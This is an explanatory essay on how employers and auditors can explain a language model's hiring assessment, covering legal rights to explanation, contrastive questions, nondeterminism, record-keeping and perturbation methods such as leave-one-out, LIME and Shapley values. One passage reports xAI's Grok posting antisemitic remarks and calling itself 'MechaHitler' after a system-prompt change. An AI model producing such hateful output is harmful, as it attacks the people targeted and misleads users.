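Outsiders can sometimes get more access than the public interface provides by agreement with the developer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

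OpenAI followed in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements partly address the objection to hidden reasoning. An assessor whose scope allowed it could compare a sample of summaries with the original chains of thought, which no customer can do, and report how often the summaries leave out something important. But if the company redacted the evidence, the public would have to take the result on trust, and both companies chose their own assessors. An assessor inside the supplier also doesn't investigate individual complaints, so the rejected applicant has to take a complaint elsewhere.

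In the European Union, the applicant can invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy enough. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not fully explain the assessment and argued that its method was a trade secret.

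The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, and a detailed account of every step would not be enough either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the hiring assistant, that could mean telling the applicant that the same CV without the three-year gap would have led to an interview.

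Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that generally exclude the right whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority or court would presumably weigh a supplier's interest in protecting its model's chains of thought from rivals in the same way, though this case concerned a credit score and the court did not consider generative models.

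The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The employer in the hiring example says that a manager approves every rejection, so the right may not apply. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when the company that receives it relies on it heavily. If the manager approves every recommendation without reading the CV, the applicant has a good argument that the assistant made the decision.

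Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applications. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

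The Act as adopted in 2024 applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Article 86 is not in that chapter, but it depends on the chapter's rules on which systems are high-risk. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before those rules apply could expect the employer to argue that the right has no effect yet.

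Article 86 places the duty to explain on the employer, not the model's supplier. The employer has no access to the model's weights or raw chain of thought, and perhaps none to its token probabilities. Unless the supplier helps, the employer will have to work out its explanation from the instructions it wrote, the CV it sent and the assessments it gets back when it changes either.

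## Deciding which property of an output to explain

Before explaining the assessment, the employer has to decide which property of it to explain. The question "Why did the model write this?" has no single answer, because the assessment is several hundred tokens long and different parts of the input may have influenced different tokens.

### How much there is to explain

Information theory measures choices in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit, and a choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits. A classifier that answers only "interview" or "reject" therefore produces at most 1 bit. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most

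$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

and an answer of 500 tokens carries at most about 8,300.

These are upper limits. A token would carry 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens were equally likely, and the text would be gibberish. In real text a few tokens usually take most of the probability, and a token that was almost certain carries almost no information. The customer-service model in the earlier toy example has four options, so its limit is 2 bits. With probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, the average, $\sum_i p_i \log_2(1/p_i)$, is 1.4 bits. Five hundred tokens at that rate would carry about 700 bits.

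The number of bits is also not the number of reasons, because some bits encode differences that don't matter to the applicant, such as "little" instead of "limited". Still, even 700 bits is far more than one explanation can cover. Schneider thinks it is nearly impossible for a user to understand the reasons for every detail.

### Why this rather than that

The question can be answered once it specifies one property of the output and an alternative to it. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021) gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what could have happened instead (the foil). The answer needs to include only what made the difference between P and Q, which is easier than listing every cause of P. For example, it can omit the model's training on English text, which helped cause the rejection but would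 also have helped cause an invitation.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods that score each input word for its influence often give the highest score to the last word, "from". That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When the question is why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the explanation highlights "dog", and when the alternative is "walking", it highlights "stop".

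One of their methods deletes each input word in turn and measures how much the target word loses compared with the foil:

$$S(x_i) = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Here $q(t \mid x)$ is the model's output for the target $t$ given the full input $x$, $f$ is the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without word $i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "barking" has a probability of 30% and "crying" 20%. Deleting "from" cuts "barking" to 2% and "crying" to 1%, so "from" scores 28 points for "barking" alone but only 28 − 19 = 9 for "barking" rather than "crying". Deleting "dog" cuts "barking" to 10% but raises "crying" to 25%, so "dog" scores 20 points for "barking" alone and 20 + 5 = 25 for "barking" rather than "crying". "From" therefore ranks higher for "barking" alone, and "dog" ranks higher when "crying" is the foil.

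Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary one and 65.6% with a contrastive one. With a second scoring method, they were right 63.1% of the time with ordinary explanations and 64.6% with contrastive ones. These gains are small, given that random guessing would score 50%, and GPT-2 is far simpler than current models. The clarity of contrastive questions is a stronger reason to use them than this result.

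The same approach works for whole answers. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) searches for a small change to the prompt that alters the answer in a way the user has chosen, such as making it contradict the original answer or be less helpful. In one of the paper's examples, an open-weight Llama model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by calling political trends complex. Without the word "right-wing" in the prompt, it gave the opposite answer. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the user must first choose the kind of difference and find a way to score it numerically. A prompt change that makes the answer less helpful may not make it contradict the original, so one answer can have several correct explanations.

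### Four questions about one assessment

The hiring assessment raises at least four questions, and each could have a different answer.

| Property | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Why reject the applicant rather than invite them? | The three-year gap in the CV |
| Factual claim | Why "limited" experience of budgets, when the CV mentions six years of it? | The CV mentions it only under "operations" |
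| Omission | Why leave out the applicant's accounting qualification rather than mention it? | The employer's instructions list the topics to cover, and qualifications are not among them |
| Tone | Why curt rather than encouraging? | The instructions ask for "direct" language |

All four answers could be true, but only the one about the gap would explain why the applicant lost the interview. An employer that explained the curt tone instead would give a faithful explanation of something the applicant had not asked about.

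The foil matters as much as the property. Suppose another applicant also had a three-year gap and got an interview. The gap cannot explain why the model preferred her, because both CVs have one, but her experience in the same industry might. The gap could still explain why the model rejected the first applicant rather than inviting them, if the model would have recommended an interview for the same CV without the gap.

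Schneider suggests that software could choose which properties to explain, such as the most surprising ones, those that affect the reader most, or whatever would satisfy the reader. Aiming to satisfy the reader seems unwise when someone has lost an interview, because the software might explain the output's tone well but not its recommendation. The person affected by the decision should choose which property to explain.

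### One text or a tendency

Kumarage and Saarela (2025) point out in *Explainability in Generative AI* that explanations of older AI models assume the same input always gives the same output, but with sampling the output can vary. The employer therefore has to choose between explaining this particular assessment and explaining how often the model rejects this applicant.

To explain the tendency, the employer needs many runs of the same input, a consistent way to classify the results, and more runs with one thing changed. Suppose the model recommends rejection in 55 of 100 runs with the gap and 45 of 100 without it. The difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced it. With 200 runs of each version, the standard error would fall to about 5 percentage points, and the same difference would be fairly good evidence that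 the gap matters.

To explain this particular text, the employer needs to know what the model might have written at each point, given the exact tokens before it. If the model gave "limited" a 30% chance as the fourth word, and nearly every continuation after "limited" ended in rejection, then the random draw of that word would be part of the explanation, even though it came long before the recommendation. To find this out, the employer needs token probabilities or the ability to restart the model partway through its answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models reject requests that supply the beginning of the answer, and their full reasoning is hidden as well. An employer using Fable 5.2 can measure the model's tendency to recommend rejection but cannot find the point where rejection became likely in this text.

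The applicant might also ask why this run rejected them when another run would not have. Both runs used the same CV, so the difference is due to chance and not to anything in the CV.

Many current models do not allow the temperature to be set to 0. Where it is allowed, this setting makes the software always take the most probable token, but it does not make outputs fully repeatable. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, using a large open-weight model, produced 80 different texts.

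The cause was rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the changed software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

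How much this variation matters depends on the property being explained. The 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the difference matters when explaining the exact wording but not when explaining why the model named that city.

In other cases, small variations matter a great deal. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect the accuracy of answers. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline decisions, which applicants have most reason to question,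 are therefore the hardest to repeat.

Temperature 0 can also misrepresent a model's tendencies. A model that gives "reject" a 55% probability and "interview" 45% will pick "reject" nearly every time at temperature 0, so a borderline case looks certain. *GYROval* (2026) describes a true-or-false test in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4.

An average can stay stable across runs while individual results change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. About 96% of the test cases were valid each time, but for 10 requirements the number of valid test cases changed between runs. An employer could likewise find that the assistant rejects the same share of applicants every week, even though some applicants would get a different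 result on a second run.

### An image example

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a nurse at work. The picture shows a smiling woman in blue scrubs, facing left, with a clipboard, in a bright corridor. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 24 bits per pixel carries at most about 25 million bits, some 3,000 times the limit for the 500-token answer. The real figure is much lower, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but someone could still ask an enormous number of questions about the picture, such as why it shows a woman rather than a man, why she is in a corridor rather than a ward, or why one hand has six fingers.

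Visual properties also need more careful definition. A reader can quote the sentence that recommends rejection, but a picture has no sentence saying that the nurse looks tired, and two viewers may disagree about whether she does. They have to agree on what counts as looking tired before anyone can explain that property or count how often it occurs.

Repeated runs help here too, because each picture starts from different random noise. If 190 of 200 pictures show a woman and 98 show the nurse facing left, then the direction this nurse faces probably came from the noise. The noise cannot explain why so many of the nurses are women, so that tendency must come from the model, the request or something the software added to the request. If the service has a setting for fixing the starting noise, a researcher could study the single picture by keeping the noise the same, changing one word of the request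 and seeing what changes in the picture.

### When the output comes from a system

What users call "the model" is often several programs working together. Schneider describes how, when a user asks a chatbot to search the internet, a separate program can run the search and add the results to the prompt, along with an instruction to base the answer on them. Someone who knows only the user's message and the reply may attribute to the model information that came from a web page.

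Hidden instructions can cause the same mistake. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The instruction led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the problem to a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July.

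If xAI is right, the instruction explains why Grok behaved this way after the update rather than before, but not why Grok followed the instruction as far as it did when another model given the same instruction might have refused. Both the instruction and the model contributed, and which one belongs in the answer depends on the foil.

In the hiring case, a search tool might find a news story about a bankrupt person with the applicant's name. The employer could then edit the CV repeatedly without changing the recommendation, and wrongly conclude that the model ignores CVs. If a recruiter had complained earlier in the same conversation about people returning from career breaks, that complaint might have caused the rejection, and a test in a new conversation would miss it.

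Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that safety checks can move a conversation to a less capable model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user didn't type can trigger a switch. Opus 5.5 may hand over to Opus 5 when a request touches on risky areas of virology. A virologist's CV could conceivably trigger this. If an employer had Opus 5.5 assess that CV and an accountant's, differences between the assessments could then come from the models as well as the applicants. The app shows a notice after a switch. Companies that use the API have to turn switching on, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that the response then names the model that answered.

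ChatGPT has had a similar system. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Nick Turley said the company was testing a router that could move sensitive conversations to another model, one message at a time. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many users found OpenAI's routing opaque, and that automatic switching for harder questions later became an optional setting.

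A model can also change while its name stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more measured, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to make GPT‑5.6 Sol more reliable with facts. An explanation of a curt reply or a false claim that a model produced before such an update may not hold afterward.

A model's behavior can change even when its weights do not. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID never change, but warns that updates to the surrounding software, such as safety checks and sampling, occasionally cause minor differences. Larger differences can come from the product built around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that several changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, had looked like a general decline in quality. One change was an instruction to write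 less. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the code worse, and the company withdrew it after four days. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. An outsider who had only one bad answer to examine would have had little chance of finding the cause.

### What to record

To run a case again, someone has to save the details when the model produces the output. The employer should keep:

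- the date and time, which show what updates came before and after
- the exact model ID it requested, and the model that the response names
- every setting, including those it left at their defaults
- the full input, meaning the system prompt, job description, CV, earlier messages, retrieved documents, tool results and any encrypted reasoning
- the complete output, with any notice of a refusal or a switch between models

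A general name is not enough to identify a model, because the model it refers to can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an August 2026 update to "chat-latest", which points to whichever model is newest. Default settings also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort unless the customer chooses otherwise, and Fable 5.2 at high effort, which can partly explain why the same request gives different results on the two models.

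Some cases are hard to repeat even with a complete record. Encrypted reasoning from Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If an auditor uses an unlinked account to resend a saved conversation, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning. The request still succeeds, so an auditor who doesn't know this could test a different input without noticing.

OpenAI lists shutdown dates for older models in its API reference, so the employer should run the repeats soon after a complaint, or on the day of the decision if it expects one. The applicant can save only the date and whatever text they received, so they should ask the employer early to keep the rest.

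## Explaining an output by changing the input

An employer that has saved the full input can run it again without part of it. If the assistant recommends rejection much less often without the sentence about a career gap, that sentence contributed to the recommendation. Researchers call this approach perturbation. It involves splitting the input into parts, removing or replacing some of them, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. No step uses weights, activations or a chain of thought, so outside access is enough.

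The result depends on how the employer splits the input. Splitting a CV into words gives hundreds of parts, and a score for "from" or "2019" would be of little use to the applicant. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method from a team based mostly at IBM. MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, which takes fewer runs of the model. Users can exclude parts of the input from scoring, as the researchers did with system prompts. The employer should score its own system prompt, because an instruction in it may have caused the rejection.

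### Turning text into a score

Measuring a change requires a number, but the model returns text. One solution is to use the probability of the original text. MExGen averages the log probability of its tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the altered input, $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original output, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before token $t$. If removing a sentence halves the probability of every token, the score falls by log 2, or about 0.69. The model generates no new text, so sampling adds no noise. But the service has to accept the original output and return a probability for each of its tokens, including those the altered input makes very unlikely, so a service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens is not enough.

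With text alone, the employer has to generate a new output and measure how similar it is to the original. One measure converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. Another, BERTScore, does this token by token. A third uses a second model to assess whether one text implies the other. Using text alone instead of log probabilities can change the explanation. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained news summaries, rankings based on log probability had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on text alone, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

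They also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners. 57% thought BERTScore was more faithful and 35% thought log probability was, even though BERTScore uses less information about the model. This result concerns plausibility, because the practitioners could not see what had produced the summaries.

Similarity is a poor score for the hiring assistant because two assessments can match almost word for word while one recommends an interview and the other does not. It is better to first choose the property to explain, here the recommendation to reject, and use the share of repeated runs with that property as the score. This score also accounts for random sampling. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that a different random draw can change the output and with it the whole explanation.

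### Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

Leave-one-out is the simplest way to score the parts. It removes each part in turn and keeps the rest. If $N$ is the set of all the parts and $v(S)$ is the score when the input contains only the parts in $S$, then the score of part $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For a CV with 20 parts, this takes 21 versions of the input: the original and one for each missing part.

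LIME, introduced for classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes several parts of the input at once. It creates many versions of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output by adding one number for each part present. The fit gives more weight to versions close to the original, and the fitted numbers serve as the explanation.

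In one of their examples, a classifier distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Someone who knew only the accuracy would have trusted the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the combined effect of the parts differs from the sum of their separate effects, even for inputs close to the original.

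The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine starting with none of the parts and adding them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the score when that part arrives, taken over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

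Here $n$ is the number of parts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the total effect of all the parts.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values for explaining models, under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per part of the input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, missing parts get zero, and a part's number never falls when a change to the model increases that part's contribution. They also found the weights that make LIME's formula produce exactly the Shapley values.

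### How well the methods work on generated text

MExGen adapts these methods to long inputs and expensive models. Its version of LIME uses only about five to ten altered inputs per part and removes at most three parts at a time. Its version of Shapley values removes only parts that are close together in the text.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the methods by deleting the parts that each one ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how fast the output changed. A higher score means the output changed faster. For Llama 3 8B answering questions about Wikipedia passages, leave-one-out scored 54.9, the LIME version 56.4 and the Shapley version 57.0. PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley-based tool, scored 38.5. All three MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations of model and data. In the eighth, PartitionSHAP scored 33.2 and the MExGen methods scored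 about 32.

They also asked two models to rank the parts of the input themselves. Granite 3.3, a small IBM model, scored 9.5 on one set of news articles, while the MExGen methods scored about 19 using log probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer on another set, scoring 13.5 while the MExGen methods scored between 13.5 and 14.1. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the remaining gap may have closed.

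This comparison scores methods by deletion, so it favours those based on deletion. It still shows that leave-one-out, which needs the least computation, performs almost as well as the others on ordinary summaries and answers. Leave-one-out does much worse when either of two parts of the input can produce the same result on its own.

### A worked example with two sentences

Suppose one sentence in the applicant's CV mentions a career gap and another mentions a short last job. The employer runs the assistant 20 times on each of four versions of the CV. The numbers are invented.

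| Sentences left in the CV | Rejections in 20 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.20 |
| Career gap only | 14 | 0.70 |
| Short last job only | 14 | 0.70 |
| Both | 15 | 0.75 |

Leave-one-out compares the rejection rate for the full CV with the rate when one sentence is removed. Removing either sentence lowers the rate only from 0.75 to 0.70, so each scores 0.05 and appears to matter little, although the two together raise the rate from 0.20 to 0.75.

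With two sentences, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. Adding the gap first raises the rate by 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and adding it second raises the rate by 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. The short job gets the same value, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.55.

LIME can give either answer, depending on how it weights the four versions. If they count equally, each sentence gets 0.275. If the version with neither sentence counts a tenth as much as the others, because it is furthest from the original, each sentence gets about 0.12. If that version does not count at all, each sentence gets 0.05.

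Leave-one-out correctly predicts that removing one sentence would hardly help the applicant. The Shapley value shows that the two sentences share a large effect, but a reader could easily take 0.275 to mean that removing the gap would cut the rejection rate by 27.5 percentage points, when it would cut it by only 5. The most useful explanation is that either sentence alone is nearly enough for a rejection, which a single score per sentence can't express. When only two or three parts of the input are under suspicion, the employer should instead report the rejection rate for each combination of them.

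Leave-one-out has the opposite problem when parts matter only in combination. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of two parts that produce an effect of 1 together and nothing separately. Removing either one eliminates the effect, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the actual effect.

### How many runs it takes

Twenty runs per version are too few to measure the smaller differences in the table. The standard error of the difference between 0.75 and 0.70 is

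$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20}} \approx 0.14$$

which is nearly three times the difference itself. The second sentence might add nothing, or it might add 20 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.02² ≈ 994 runs, or about 1,000 for each version. The rise from 0.20 to 0.70 has a similar standard error but is ten times as large, so 20 runs are enough to establish it. An employer on a limited budget can find the large effects and should not try to rank the small ones.

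The number of versions is a bigger problem for Shapley values. A CV with 20 parts has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, subsets. At 20 runs each, an exact calculation would take about 21 million runs, compared with 420 for leave-one-out. Naudot and colleagues note that reasoning models make the problem worse, because every run includes a chain of thought.

With sampling, Shapley values are also no longer guaranteed to add up to the total effect. Both sentences' values depend on the version with only the gap. If the employer runs that version separately for each sentence and gets 14 rejections the first time and 12 the second, the short job's value becomes 0.325 and the total becomes 0.60 instead of 0.55. Naudot and colleagues solve this by saving each result and reusing it, but they warn that this can make the model look less random than it is.

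They also tested approximations that need fewer queries, asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a likely illness from a list of symptoms. One method varies only a few neighbouring parts at a time and always keeps the rest. With three parts at a time, a 20-part CV needs at most 144 versions. This method agreed with the full Shapley calculation more consistently than leave-one-out did. However, if the gap is on the first page of the CV and the short job is on the last, the method never removes both together, so it cannot show that either one is enough.

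The published MExGen results came from models set to always choose the most probable token, so one run per altered input was enough. An employer whose model does not allow this setting has to run each altered input several times.

### Unnatural text and repeated facts

Deleting part of a text can leave something the model would rarely encounter in practice. The output may then change because the text looks odd rather than because the deleted part mattered. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be, using tests of whether several recent models can tell if one statement follows from another. When the researchers removed all the nouns, one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave the same answer to 96–99% of the questions, compared with 51–64% for the most common answer on intact text. Part of the drop in accuracy came from this shift towards one answer rather than from lost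 information. Some other models, from the OLMo 3 family, shifted much less.

Removing one sentence from a CV changes it less than removing every noun, but the hiring assistant might still reject CVs that look incomplete. Every deletion would then raise the rejection rate, and irrelevant sentences would seem to have helped the applicant. The employer can check for this by deleting a few sentences that should not matter, such as the one about hobbies. If these deletions change the recommendation as much as deleting the suspected sentence does, the cause is probably the deletion itself rather than what the sentence said.

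Replacing part of the input instead of deleting it avoids some of these problems. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates Shapley values for parts of survey prompts by switching each part between a particular value and an average one, so the prompt is always complete. This is harder with free text. Amara and colleagues give the example "My sister went to the park and saw a", in which "school" or "basement" could replace "park". Each replacement may change the next word differently, so the score for "park" also depends on which replacement is used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a language model to fill the gaps left by deleted words and found no measurable improvement over plain deletion.

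Deleting one part of the input can also mislead when another part contains the same fact. If the employer deletes the sentence "I took a career break from 2020 to 2023", the dates of the jobs before and after it still show three missing years, now without an explanation. The rejection rate may stay the same or rise, and the employer may wrongly conclude that the gap did not matter. The sign of this failure is that removing either part alone changes the rejection rate little, while removing both changes it a lot. A CV with 20 parts has 190 pairs, so it makes sense to start with pairs that concern the same fact, or to treat all mentions of a fact as one part.

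No better formula will remove this difficulty entirely. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The authors checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

### When the methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. The gradient methods use access to the model's internals to estimate how small changes to the input would affect the output. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers listed the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists.

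How the input is divided into parts also matters. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had often found that explanations disagreed, usually over which features ranked highest or whether a feature counted for or against the result. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal and another in which it counted against it. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed people either resolving disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them.

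The news model was a small network of a type no longer used for such tasks, so the exact figures may not hold for current models, but the underlying problem still applies to them. In the hiring example, leave-one-out gave 0.05 and Shapley values gave 0.275 from the same 80 runs, and both calculations were correct. Methods may disagree only because they measure different things.

Noise is another cause. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the scores from one gradient method with the actual effects of editing tokens in small open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The match was weaker when the comparison included every token. The authors suspect this is because most tokens score close to zero, where noise matters more. Disagreement about the order of low-scoring parts is therefore much less worrying than disagreement about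 which part matters most.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting what happens when an input changes. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, meet both conditions.

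For example, suppose a model considers only the length of a career gap and rejects 70% of applicants with a three-year gap. Completeness requires the score to be 0.70 minus the average rejection rate in the baseline. If that average is also 0.70, the score is zero, whether the rejection rate around three years rises, falls or stays the same with each extra month. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the score whether a shorter gap would have helped.

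The main theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behavior near the input and any score, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot reliably distinguish a model in which the feature matters from one in which it does not. In the authors' terms, any test based on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the share of real effects that the test detects and specificity is the share of non-effects that it correctly dismisses, both in the worst case. A test that detects at least 80% of real effects can then guarantee to dismiss no more than 20% of the non-effects. Ignoring the scores and guessing at random would do equally well.

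The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. According to the paper, it also works for discrete features with more than a few values. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere, which is true of most neural networks. The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so it leaves open whether the scores work on models that people actually train.

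Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but none did well on images.

The theorem does not directly cover the calculation for the two sentences, because each sentence is either present or absent. The Shapley values in that calculation were still misleading about the effect of removing one sentence, but they reflected a real joint effect. The theorem is more relevant to questions about amounts, such as whether a gap of two years instead of three would have led to an interview.

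The paper's remedy is to define a concrete question first and then answer it by running the model directly. The number of trials needed depends on how broad the question is. The paper considers whether a 5% change in the input can change the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. If only one feature varies, five random trials would have at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, according to the paper's formula. If ten features vary together, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. These figures assume that the model always returns the same number for the same input, so sampling would require more trials. The applicant's question about a two-year gap is much narrower and needs only two versions of the CV.

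### Changing one fact and keeping the text natural

To ask such a question directly, the employer can write a version of the CV that differs in one fact but still reads like a real CV, which researchers call a counterfactual edit. For example, the employer might change a three-year gap to a two-year gap everywhere it appears, including in the dates, and leave everything else alone. Unlike deletion, this leaves no holes in the text and doesn't miss repeated mentions.

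A language model can write the edits. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared two kinds of edits: those in which a language model replaced important words, and simpler ones that, for example, erased or masked them. The language model's edits stayed similar to the text that the tested models normally handle, even when those models had no special training on the task. Someone still has to read each edit, because a model that rewrites a CV may also improve the style or add an achievement.

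Even a careful edit can change more than one thing. The employer could close the three-year gap by extending the job before it, but this would also add three years of experience. It could instead move all the earlier dates forward by three years, but then the applicant would appear to have graduated later and might seem younger. If both edits reduce the rejection rate by about the same amount, the gap is a more likely cause than experience or age.

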